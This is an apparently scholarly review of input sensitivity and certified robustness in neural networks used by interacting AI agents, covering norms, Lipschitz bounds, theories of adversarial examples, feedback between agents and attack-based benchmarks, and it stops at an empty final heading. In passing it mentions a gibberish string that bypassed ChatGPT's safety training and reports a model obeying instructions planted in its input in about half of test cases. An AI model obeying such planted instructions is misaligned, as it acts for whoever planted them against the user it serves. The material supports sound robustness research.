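# Input sensitivity of neural networks in interacting AI agents, and methods for certifying robustness

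## How one agent's behaviour becomes another network's input

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Its output can change greatly when its input changes only slightly, a property called input sensitivity. Researchers have studied this property mostly in single networks, especially image classifiers, where a faint pattern of noise can change the label from "panda" to "gibbon". Input sensitivity also matters when several AI agents (programs that choose actions based on what they observe) share an environment, because each agent's input then depends partly on what the others did. A small change in one agent's behaviour may slightly change another agent's input and, as a result, greatly change that agent's behaviour.

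Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, gave this possibility a name. The three work at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, and their study lists seventeen ways in which a system of interacting agents could go wrong as a whole. One of them is Observation Sensitivity, the risk that the system performs worse when patterns of behaviour or interaction change. They file it under communication risks. The part of their case that concerns neural networks takes up only a few sentences, and it comes to this:

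1. A small change in the input of a neural network can cause a big change in its output.
2. When agents interact, traces of the interaction are part of what each agent observes, and so part of its network's input.
3. An agent that is not robust to such changes can therefore start to behave differently after a small change in the interaction.

As a statement about what can happen, this is hard to fault. It leaves open how often it happens and how large the effect is. It also stops short of the risk as defined, since one agent behaving differently need not make the whole system perform worse. Darius and colleagues report no experiment on the point. For the claim that small input changes can have big effects they cite one work, by Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. (They wrote this part of the study with the help of AI-made paper summaries,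 which they checked.)

The cited paper supports the claim, but it is a position paper defending research on provable robustness, and its examples all come from single models. Besides the panda, Mangal and colleagues show a recording that people hear as "What is the time?" but a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting", and a gibberish string that bypasses ChatGPT's safety training. In each case, someone searched for a harmful change. A neighbouring agent usually isn't searching for one, so the examples do not settle whether ordinary interaction produces such changes.

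### The loop of observation and action

A network takes in a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and once they are fixed, the same input gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences.

When the network controls an agent, this function is the agent's policy. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning, where agents are trained by trial and reward. The network receives a representation of the environment's state and outputs either an action or a probability for each available action. If it outputs an action, then a = π(o), where π is the policy, o is the observation and a is the action. After the agent acts, the environment moves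 to a new state and returns a reward, and the agent observes again.

With several agents, the next state depends on all their actions together. In most formulations the agents act simultaneously, so agent 1's action at time t cannot affect agent 2's action at time t. It changes the state at time t + 1, which changes agent 2's next observation and, through agent 2's policy, its next action. That action then affects agent 1's observation one step later. The effect can last longer if a policy takes the whole history of observations as input, as Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) assume in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Something a neighbour did at the start is then still part of the input at the end.

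One agent's behaviour most simply enters another network's input through observed state. In Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, a small open-source test environment, three agents on a plane have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each can stay still or move left, right, down or up, and each observes eighteen numbers: two for its own velocity, two for its own position, six for the relative positions of the landmarks, four for the relative positions of the other two agents, and four for message slots. If a neighbour moves 0.1 to the left while the observing agent stays still, one of the eighteen numbers falls by 0.1.

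The agents in that game are silent, so the message slots stay at zero. Farama Foundation's *MPE* documents related games in which an agent can broadcast a message as part of its action. By default, the agent picks the message from a set of two to ten options, and the message then becomes part of the observation of every agent allowed to receive it. For agents built on language models, the input is text. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which several copies of the model Claude work together on a software project, each with a mailbox file that its teammates write to.

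The same teams also share memory through a common task list, on which every item is pending, in progress or completed. When one agent marks a task as completed, any task that was waiting only for that one becomes available, and a teammate that has finished its own work may claim it. A one-word change in a file can therefore lead another agent to start a new task without any message between the two.

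### How large a change is, and when a network withstands it

A perturbation is a change to an input, whether it comes from an attacker, a noisy sensor or another agent's behaviour. To call one small, one needs a measure of size. The literature mostly uses norms, which turn a whole list of changes into a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one entry. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add the squares and take the root. Suppose an input of three numbers goes from (0.5, 0.1, −0.4) to (0.6, −0.1, −0.2). The perturbation, δ, is (0.1, −0.2, 0.2), and its two sizes are

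‖δ‖∞ = max(0.1, 0.2, 0.2) = 0.2

‖δ‖2 = √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = √0.09 = 0.3

If perturbations of size up to ε = 0.25 are allowed, this perturbation qualifies under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2. The gap between the two measures can widen as inputs get longer. A change of 0.1 in every one of *Simple Spread*'s eighteen numbers has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of about 0.42. The neighbour's sideways drift changes only one number, so its size is 0.1 under both.

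Mangal and colleagues call a network F locally robust at an input x, for a given norm and ε, if F(x′) = F(x) for every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Their definition is for classifiers, which pick one label from a finite set, and it applies directly to an agent that picks one of five moves. They note that definitions for continuous outputs, such as a steering angle, differ with the application.

Local robustness requires the decision to stay the same under every perturbation up to size ε. Testing a thousand harmless perturbations does not establish this, because an untested one could still change the decision. Some researchers therefore look for certificates, which are proofs or statistical guarantees that cover all these perturbations at once. The property holds or fails at each input separately, so an agent may be locally robust in open space but not beside a neighbour. Local robustness concerns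 only whether the decision changes, whereas input sensitivity is how far the output moves for a change of a given size. The upper limit of this sensitivity over all inputs is the network's Lipschitz constant.

### Sensible responses, learning and chance

A policy that always moves left is locally robust everywhere but useless, so a changed decision is not in itself a fault. An agent in *Simple Spread* that is heading for a landmark ought to turn away when a neighbour will get there first, and at some point a tiny change in the neighbour's position determines which of them is closer. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) gives an example in which inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and the correct label is 1 if the first coordinate exceeds one half and 0 otherwise. A classifier that labels every point correctly still fails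 local robustness at all points within ε of the dividing line, which make up a share 2ε of the total. For ε = 0.05, that is one input in ten.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the standard measure of robustness, which compares the network's answer at the changed input x′ with the correct answer at the original input x. Under that measure, even the true relation between inputs and labels is not optimally robust. They propose comparing the network's answer at x′ with the correct answer at x′. In a toy test with one-number inputs and 60,000 training examples, a network trained by the standard rule was too smooth and missed the true curve, while one trained by their rule followed it closely.

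The measure Pang and colleagues use seems better for interacting agents, since another agent's movements usually carry information that the network should use. But it is harder to apply because it requires knowing the right answer at x′. Pang and colleagues knew it in the toy test only because they had access to the true distribution, which they acknowledge is never available in practice.

Behaviour can also shift because agents are still learning. Papoudakis and colleagues illustrate this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. One player comes to favour paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first adapts in turn, and the cycle may never end. Researchers call this non-stationarity because, from each agent's perspective, the environment keeps changing. An update changes a player's policy, so the player may respond differently to the same observation afterwards, even without any perturbation.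 *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected reward can also change while its own policy and the environment's rules stay fixed, because the other agents have updated their policies.

Darius and colleagues count non-stationarity as an instance of Observation Sensitivity. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Everett and Roberts in which one agent abruptly switches strategy, and a learning algorithm that doesn't account for the switch does worse than algorithms that do. That looks more like too little reaction than too much. A broad term can cover both problems, but evidence that learning agents keep adapting to one another is not evidence that a network with fixed weights overreacts to a small change of input. The distinction can be less clear for language model agents, because their behaviour may drift over a long task while their weights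 stay the same. If the drift comes from a growing conversation or memory file, it is a response to changing input.

An agent's behaviour can also vary by chance. Many policies output probabilities, from which the program draws an action at random, and language models normally do this for every word or piece of a word. Switching the randomness off does not always make outputs repeatable. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) reviews work in which outputs varied across identical requests even under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most likely continuation, and on hosted services that were supposed to be deterministic.

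Fixing the random seed does not guarantee identical reruns either. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain on a user's behalf, ran its models on vLLM, a common program for serving language models. Because of how vLLM batches requests, reruns can differ even under the same seed. In three runs with different seeds but the same scenarios, the model Qwen3.5-9B obeyed instructions planted in its input in 57, 46 and 47 percent of cases. Its main success rate in those runs was 30, 30 and 29 percent, so the noise in one measure is not a reliable guide to the noise in another.

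### What an experiment has to hold fixed

Few designs include all four things an experimenter must do to attribute a change in behaviour to input sensitivity: freeze the weights, change only one part of the input, establish whether the right action has changed, and establish how much the behaviour varies when nothing has changed.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives language model agents each task in an original and an altered version, which changes one of four sources of information: the user's request, the written procedures, the description of the tools, or the context carried over from earlier, such as dialogue history and retrieved memory. A separate model then checks that only one source has changed, that the goal is the same and that the task is still solvable. The right action can still change, because when the alteration removes a fact the agent needs, the agent has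 to ask for it.

The study is weaker in how it handles chance. Each model attempts 25 tasks in 12 altered versions, with one run per altered task, for a total of 300 episodes per benchmark. Xu and colleagues attribute any difference between the original and altered versions in a pair to the alteration. A single pair can't establish this, because the original version might also have failed on a second try. An average over 300 episodes is much safer, but it still needs an estimate of how much the results would change if the unaltered tasks were simply repeated.

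*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) studies how people and language models judge when a facilitator should step into an online discussion. It includes the missing control by testing the models on the original prompt five times, as well as on five differently worded prompts. If agreement among the reworded runs is no lower than agreement among the repeats, the rewording had no visible effect. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) applies the repeated-input part of this design to agents that call software tools.

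*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines separate scores for consistency and robustness. The consistency score comes from running each task several times under identical conditions and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The robustness score is the success rate after a harmless change, such as a paraphrase or a reordering of data fields, divided by the original success rate and capped at 1. This ratio is informative about overall performance but can miss input sensitivity entirely. If a paraphrase makes the agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the score is still 1 even though twenty outcomes have changed, so a test of input sensitivity has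 to compare decisions input by input.

These designs all alter what a single agent receives. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to interaction, with a version of the marshmallow test in which an agent can take a reward early. It varies, among other factors, whether agents observe their peers' actions, while keeping the prompts fixed. This isolates the effect of seeing any peer actions at all, which is a large change to the input. An experimenter could measure sensitivity to a small change by keeping the peers visible throughout and altering a single action by one of them.

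An experimenter can measure the input sensitivity of a single policy by replaying a recorded observation with one entry altered and checking how the next action changes. In live interaction, the other agents respond to that changed action, so the next input may differ by much more or less than the original alteration. To find out whether the effect grows (amplification) or dies away (attenuation) as the agents respond to one another, the experimenter has to run the loop many times from the same starting point, with and without the alteration. The two measurements can disagree, because a highly sensitive policy may have little effect when the surrounding agents are steady, while several agents with mildly sensitive policies may keep reacting to one another without settling down.

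## What the mathematics says about small changes and large effects

The measurement of a single policy corresponds mathematically to the slope of the function its network computes, and that of a loop of agents to the product of the agents' sensitivities to one another.

### The slope of a network

A function with one input and one output has a single slope at each point, its derivative. A network has many inputs and outputs, so it has one slope for every pair of them. The table of all these slopes is the Jacobian, J. The entry in row i and column j is ∂f_i/∂x_j, the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. For a small perturbation δ,

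f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

Suppose a policy has two inputs and two scores, and the rows of its Jacobian at some point are (3, 0) and (−1, 0.5). If the inputs rise by 0.01 and 0.02, the first score rises by 0.03, and the second does not change because the inputs' contributions of −0.01 and 0.01 cancel.

The Jacobian describes sensitivity near one input. The Lipschitz constant covers all inputs: it is the smallest number K for which

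‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair x and x′. Computing K exactly for a large network is hard, but an upper bound is easy to derive. A typical layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where W holds the weights and b is a list of constants. When two inputs pass through the layer, b cancels out of the difference between them. Multiplying by W stretches that difference by at most ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W, and taking the maximum with zero never pushes two numbers further apart. So the layer's constant is at most ‖W‖. The second layer then receives a change of at most ‖W1‖‖δ‖ and stretches it by at most ‖W2‖, and so on up to the last layer, L:

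K ≤ ‖W1‖ × ‖W2‖ × … × ‖WL‖

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gives an upper bound on how much each of the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, can amplify a change in its input. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, which bounds the amplification of the whole network, is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues note that a small bound guarantees that no harmful small changes exist, but a large bound does not show that they do.

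The bound can be very loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change by its maximum. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave positive inputs unchanged. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares computed bounds with the largest ratio of output change to input change in a sample. For a public copy of AlexNet, the bound was 2,510 and the largest observed ratio was 0.00732. For GoogleNet, a deeper classifier, they were 9.67 × 10¹² and 0.0484. The true constant lies between the two figures, since a sample can easily miss the inputs where the output changes fastest.

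### Worst-case and typical changes

A sample misses the steep directions because they are rare, as a model with no layers at all can show. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, the number in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and each input may change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If every input moves in the direction of its weight's sign, all the contributions add up:

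3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel. The typical size of the sum then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

Each input changes by the same magnitude in both cases, so the perturbations have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but their effects differ by a factor of 55. Random signs would shift the score by at least 0.1 only about once in a hundred million tries.

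This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also uses it to explain why adding random noise during training does little to protect a network. Random noise is almost never aligned with the weights. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed the difference between crafted changes and random noise in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Changes crafted for that network, with an average size of 0.062 per pixel, made it fail on every test image. Random noise of size 0.06 raised its error rate only from 2 percent to 2.2 percent.

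The worst case matters when an attacker chooses the perturbation, while the average matters for sensor noise. Another agent's behaviour fits neither description well. The agent isn't trying to shift the input in the direction that changes the output most, but its effects on the input aren't independent random signs either, because one movement can shift many inputs together in a fixed pattern. When the weights are of equal size, aligned changes affect the output more than random ones by a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. This factor is only about 4 for the eighteen numbers that an agent in *Simple Spread* observes. Research on image networks may therefore exaggerate the difference between crafted and accidental changes for agents with few inputs.

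### How a small shift becomes a different action

The effects described so far are continuous, and halving the perturbation also halves the bound on its effect. This continuity is lost when a program turns scores into a decision. Suppose a policy scores "left" at 2.01 and "right" at 2.00, and the program picks the higher score. The margin is only 0.01, so lowering the score for "left" by 0.017, the typical effect of random signs in the linear example, makes the agent go right instead. With a margin of 0.5, a perturbation with random signs would almost never change the decision, but the aligned perturbation still would.

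The step from scores to action has no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change can flip the action when the top scores are nearly tied. If the top score leads the second-highest by a margin m, and its lead over any other score changes by at most K per unit of input perturbation, then no perturbation smaller than m/K can change the action. Lipschitz-based certificates use this bound.

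Drawing the action at random, with probabilities set by the scores, makes the jump smaller. The usual formula turns a difference g between two scores into the probability 1/(1 + e^−g), so the same drop of 0.017 lowers the chance of "left" from 50.2 to 49.8 percent. The probabilities hardly change, although any single draw is still either left or right. Language models also select each token (a word or piece of a word) using scores, and each selected token becomes part of the input for the next step. Once a small change alters which of two nearly tied tokens is selected, the input for every later step contains a different token, and the change is no longer small.

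A near-tie between two actions may do no harm to the agent itself, since actions with almost equal scores may be about equally good. The choice still matters to its neighbours, because they observe the action and not the scores.

### Rival explanations of adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network err. The linear example shows how they can arise, but it doesn't explain why training produces networks that are vulnerable to them. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

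Goodfellow and colleagues attribute deep networks' sensitivity to small changes to near-linearity, rather than to the jaggedness suspected after Szegedy and colleagues' discovery. They argue that designers make networks nearly linear because such networks are easier to train, and that small changes to many inputs can then add up to a large effect, as they do in a weighted sum. Their evidence is an attack that should work only if this explanation is right. It computes the slope of the network's error once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a type of network that normally misclassified about 1 percent of images misclassified 89.4 percent after this single step.

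*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) refutes the premise that a network is strictly linear around an image. Networks of the usual kind are made of many linear pieces joined at the edges, and the paper computes exactly which pieces lie on the line between an image and its altered version. It finds many, and more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This does less damage to the argument as a whole, because many pieces can have nearly the same slope, and the one-step attack works well in any case.

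Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, instead attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data that do predict the label but that people don't notice and a small perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns. To test this explanation, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. It classified 63.3 percent correctly when they had picked the new classes at random. When they had always relabelled each class as the same wrong class, so that learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers, it still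 classified 43.7 percent correctly, far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the labels of real images.

This is strong evidence that fragile predictive patterns exist, though Ilyas and colleagues say there may be other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got 62.0 and 33.4 percent. To find out how many adversarial examples exploit such patterns, they trained four more networks for each attacked one, differing only in their random starting weights. If a perturbation changes a real pattern in the data, it should affect the other four as well. With perturbations of up to 3/255 per pixel, about 40 percent of successful attacks left the other networks' output almost unchanged. At 8/255, the share was 0.2 percent. Many of the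 smallest harmful changes therefore exploit a quirk of one particular network.

Agents whose networks learned from similar data may share fragile patterns, so one small change in a common environment could alter the behavior of several of them at once. A quirk of a single network, by contrast, would affect only the agents that run a copy of it.

A third explanation needs no facts about training at all. On a sphere in many dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. A cap that covers just 1 percent of the surface therefore reaches almost to the equator, which puts it close to most points. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, prove that the same holds for the errors of any classifier on such data. If it is right with probability p on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance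 from a point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.99 and n = 500 this comes to 0.10. They also trained a network to tell two such spheres apart, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. A directed search nevertheless found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

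The theorem applies only if the network makes some errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, it reached a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. Real images also don't fill a sphere evenly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) instead assume that real data occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface within the space of possible inputs. A network can then classify points on the surface well but misclassify points just off it, and many directions lead off the surface. This account seems more relevant to interacting agents, because a partner's unfamiliar behaviour can produce observations that never occurred in training.

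Networks may also be too small to be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d inputs each and labels that contain some noise. They prove that if a model with p parameters fits the examples more closely than the noise warrants, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

√(nd/p)

The proof uses the fact that, for many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant K is nearly constant over most of the space. The chance that one such function, fixed in advance, matches n random labels is therefore tiny, at most about e^(−nd/K²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to match by chance, p must be at least about nd/K², which rearranges to the bound on K. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, a model with one parameter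 per image needs a constant of the order of 28, while a model with 47 million parameters can have one of the order of 1.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption about the distribution and get a weaker bound, √(n/p). Bubeck and Sellke's main theorem uses squared error to measure fit, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extends such laws to the error measures common in classification. The law has two limits as an explanation of adversarial examples. First, having enough parameters makes a smooth fit possible, but training may not find it. Second, the Lipschitz constant depends on the function's steepest slope anywhere, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. They also give an estimate, which they call highly speculative, that a robust model for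 ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, ten to a thousand times as many as the robustly trained networks of the time.

The most recent explanation is that networks seem to represent concepts, or features, as directions in the space of their internal values, and often represent more features than that space has dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others. With three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, increasing one by 1 changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5. In normal use, few features are active at once and the interference stays small. An attacker can change many features slightly at once so that their interference adds up on one target. This is the same arithmetic as in the weighted sum, applied to internal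 features instead of inputs.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could control the amount of superposition. They used the arrangement of the features to calculate the perturbation that best closes the margin between two classes. A standard attack found perturbations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions). When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks on one network also worked on another in 5 percent of cases when the two arranged their features differently, and in 98 percent when the training data had forced the arrangements to be nearly the same.

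Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that more superposition made small models more vulnerable to attacks, and that training the models to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, using an indirect measure of superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary.

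These explanations can all be true. Fragile patterns in the data would make a network sensitive to some directions, and superposition would add others. *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) reviews proofs that adversarial examples exist even in networks with random weights, so neither patterns in the data nor training can be the whole cause. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a full understanding was still out of reach, and the later work adds a mechanism but does not settle how much each mechanism contributes. None of the five accounts gives the probability that a neighbouring agent's ordinary behaviour produces a small change that is harmful.

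### When two agents respond to each other

Suppose two agents take turns, each responding to the other's latest action. Let g2, the gain of agent 2, be the most that its action can change per unit of change in agent 1's action, and define g1 the same way for agent 1. An agent's gain is at most the Lipschitz constant of the environment, which maps the other agent's action to an observation, times that of the agent's policy, which maps the observation to an action. The reasoning is the same as for the layers of a network.

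Now change agent 1's action by an amount of size D. Agent 2's response changes by at most g2D, and agent 1's response to that by at most g1g2D. Each further round multiplies the limit by the same product, so after k rounds the change in agent 1's action is at most

(g1g2)^k × D

If the product of the two agents' gains is 1.2, a disturbance can grow by up to a factor of 6.2 over ten rounds, whereas if the product is 0.8, at most 11% of the disturbance remains. Only the product matters, so a disturbance still shrinks when an agent with a gain of 3 is paired with one with a gain of 0.25.

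The requirement that g1g2 be less than 1 is the small-gain condition, a standard tool of control theory. It also limits the effect of repeated disturbances. If a new disturbance of size D enters in every round and the product is 0.8, the combined effect never exceeds D(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5D. In most environments the effects of past events persist, so an agent pushed to one side stays there until it moves back. The condition still applies in such cases, but each gain must compare an agent's whole sequence of outputs with its whole sequence of inputs.

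A disturbance can grow when the product of the gains is above 1, but it need not, because each gain is a worst case and one agent's worst-case response may not trigger the other's. Suppose each of two agents responds only to its neighbour's sideways movements, by moving three times as far up or down. The product of the gains is 9. But if agent 1 shifts sideways, agent 2 moves vertically, agent 1 doesn't respond, and the disturbance is gone after one round. The gains may also be large only in situations that the agents never enter. Any growth that does begin must eventually stop, because an agent can't exceed its top speed or leave the arena.

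If a policy picks the top-scoring action, its gain is unlimited near a tie between actions, so the small-gain condition can't hold for all inputs. But if the policy is locally robust at its current observation and the perturbation is within the size that robustness covers, the action doesn't change. A loop of such agents can therefore keep the same actions through many small disturbances, then respond to a slightly larger one with an entirely different action.

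### Feedback, chaos and learning

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses such feedback loops, which can amplify or dampen a system's behaviour, as one of seven risk factors, under the name "destabilising dynamics". Its main example is the crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another. Later studies concluded that the trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The example shows how fast an automated loop can run, but it is not evidence about the input sensitivity of neural networks.

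Their report also covers chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to completely different outcomes. The studies it cites find chaos in many settings where several agents learn at once, and some find that it becomes typical as the number of agents grows. Most work on such dynamics uses small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos in frontier AI systems.

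Like non-stationarity, most of this concerns agents that are still learning, not fixed networks. Hammond and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the agents' strategies vary or only their actions and the state of the environment. When learning is chaotic, two groups of agents with almost the same initial strategies end up with very different ones after many updates. This can happen without a sensitive network, or any network at all, because a strategy in rock-paper-scissors can be just three probabilities.

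Fixed networks can produce chaos as well. Suppose agent 1 responds to a number x with 1 − 2|x|, which a network with two hidden units can compute exactly, and agent 2 repeats what it receives. The gains are 2 and 1. Starting from 0.3, the loop produces 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and −0.2. Starting from 0.301, it produces 0.398, 0.204, 0.592 and −0.184. The gap doubles each round for eight rounds, growing from 0.001 to 0.256, and after ten rounds the two runs are at −0.2 and −0.776. Both runs always stay between −1 and 1. Freezing the weights would stop chaos that comes from learning, but it would not prevent this kind.

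## Perturbation tests on single models

The direct way to measure a model's input sensitivity is to change its input, keep everything else fixed and count how often the output changes. Random changes, such as noise or typing errors, show how a model behaves in everyday conditions, while a search for the most harmful change shows how badly it can fail.

### Searching for the worst change

Adversarial attacks are searches for the most harmful change. The standard attack on image classifiers, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack many times. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the procedure. It starts from a random perturbation δ within the allowed size ε. At each step the program computes the slope of the network's error at the current image, moves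 every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the error, and trims any pixel that has moved by more than ε:

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(slope of the error), −ε, ε)

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel can reach the limit in four steps. Later steps can still move it back, because the slope changes as the image changes.

If the search succeeds at an input, the network is not locally robust there, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is. An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on sensitivity. A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack, which is an upper bound on the share where it is both correct and locally robust.

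The choice of attack noticeably changes the measured robust accuracy. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports a robust accuracy of 78.2 percent for its best model on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD, but 75.3 percent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. PGD therefore missed harmful changes for at least 2.9 percent of the images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) cites a large comparison in which AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers for almost every defence. The paper's public leaderboard, also called RobustBench, accepts results from attacks designed against a particular model as well, since even AutoAttack can miss harmful changes.

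Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, point out that robust accuracy also depends on the norm and the settings, and treat no attack as the ground truth. Their alternative computes one slope per image and checks whether the network is most sensitive where the image has visible structure. It ranks pairs of models in the same order as the attacks about 84 percent of the time but, like the attacks, doesn't prove anything about a model's robustness.

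### How robust image classifiers are now

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in undefended networks in 2013. The main defence since then has been adversarial training, which teaches the network to correctly classify adversarially perturbed versions of its training images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 such models from RobustBench. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly and 75.3 percent under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255, so the attack overturns about one in five of its correct answers. Researchers usually allow half that perturbation on ImageNet, whose standard test has a thousand categories. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four strong models on ImageNet. The best classified 79.7 percent of unaltered images correctly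 and 62.3 percent under an attack that changed no pixel by more than 1.6 percent of its range.

This protection reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In Bunzel's comparison, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than standard models of the same or a similar architecture, depending on the benchmark.

Larger models and more training data improve robustness, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on synthetic versions of CIFAR-10 and fitted a formula to the results. Their best model, trained on 300 million images, reached 74 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. People also scored about 90 percent on the attacked images, because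 some perturbations changed an image so much that its original label no longer fitted. The best score has hardly changed since. Bunzel's July 2026 collection contains no CIFAR-10 model from after 2024, which could mean the problem is hard or researchers have lost interest in it.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested how scale affects robustness in 36 vision models, most of them without adversarial training. They applied visible changes to images, such as translucent geometric patterns, noise and artistic styles, and measured the share of correctly classified images that each model then got wrong. This share fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data. The two estimates overlap because larger models also tended to have more training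 data. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, lost 10.3 percent of its correct answers. Models with about 155 times as much training data came close to that result but did not beat it, which suggests that data quality matters a good deal.

Another kind of scaling is to use more computation when answering. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studied this in models that take both images and text, by adding text to the model's context during an attack on the image. It reports that the extra text helped significantly only when it clarified how to avoid the attack.

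A network with high robust accuracy resists small changes to ordinary images, but it may still draw the line between categories where people would not. Reznik and colleagues generated images that two robust classifiers label differently and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to generate the images matched people's choices about half the time, largely because of the design, since exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers can match each choice. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no role in generating the images. They agreed with the participants 67.3 percent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time.

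### Wording, format and typing errors

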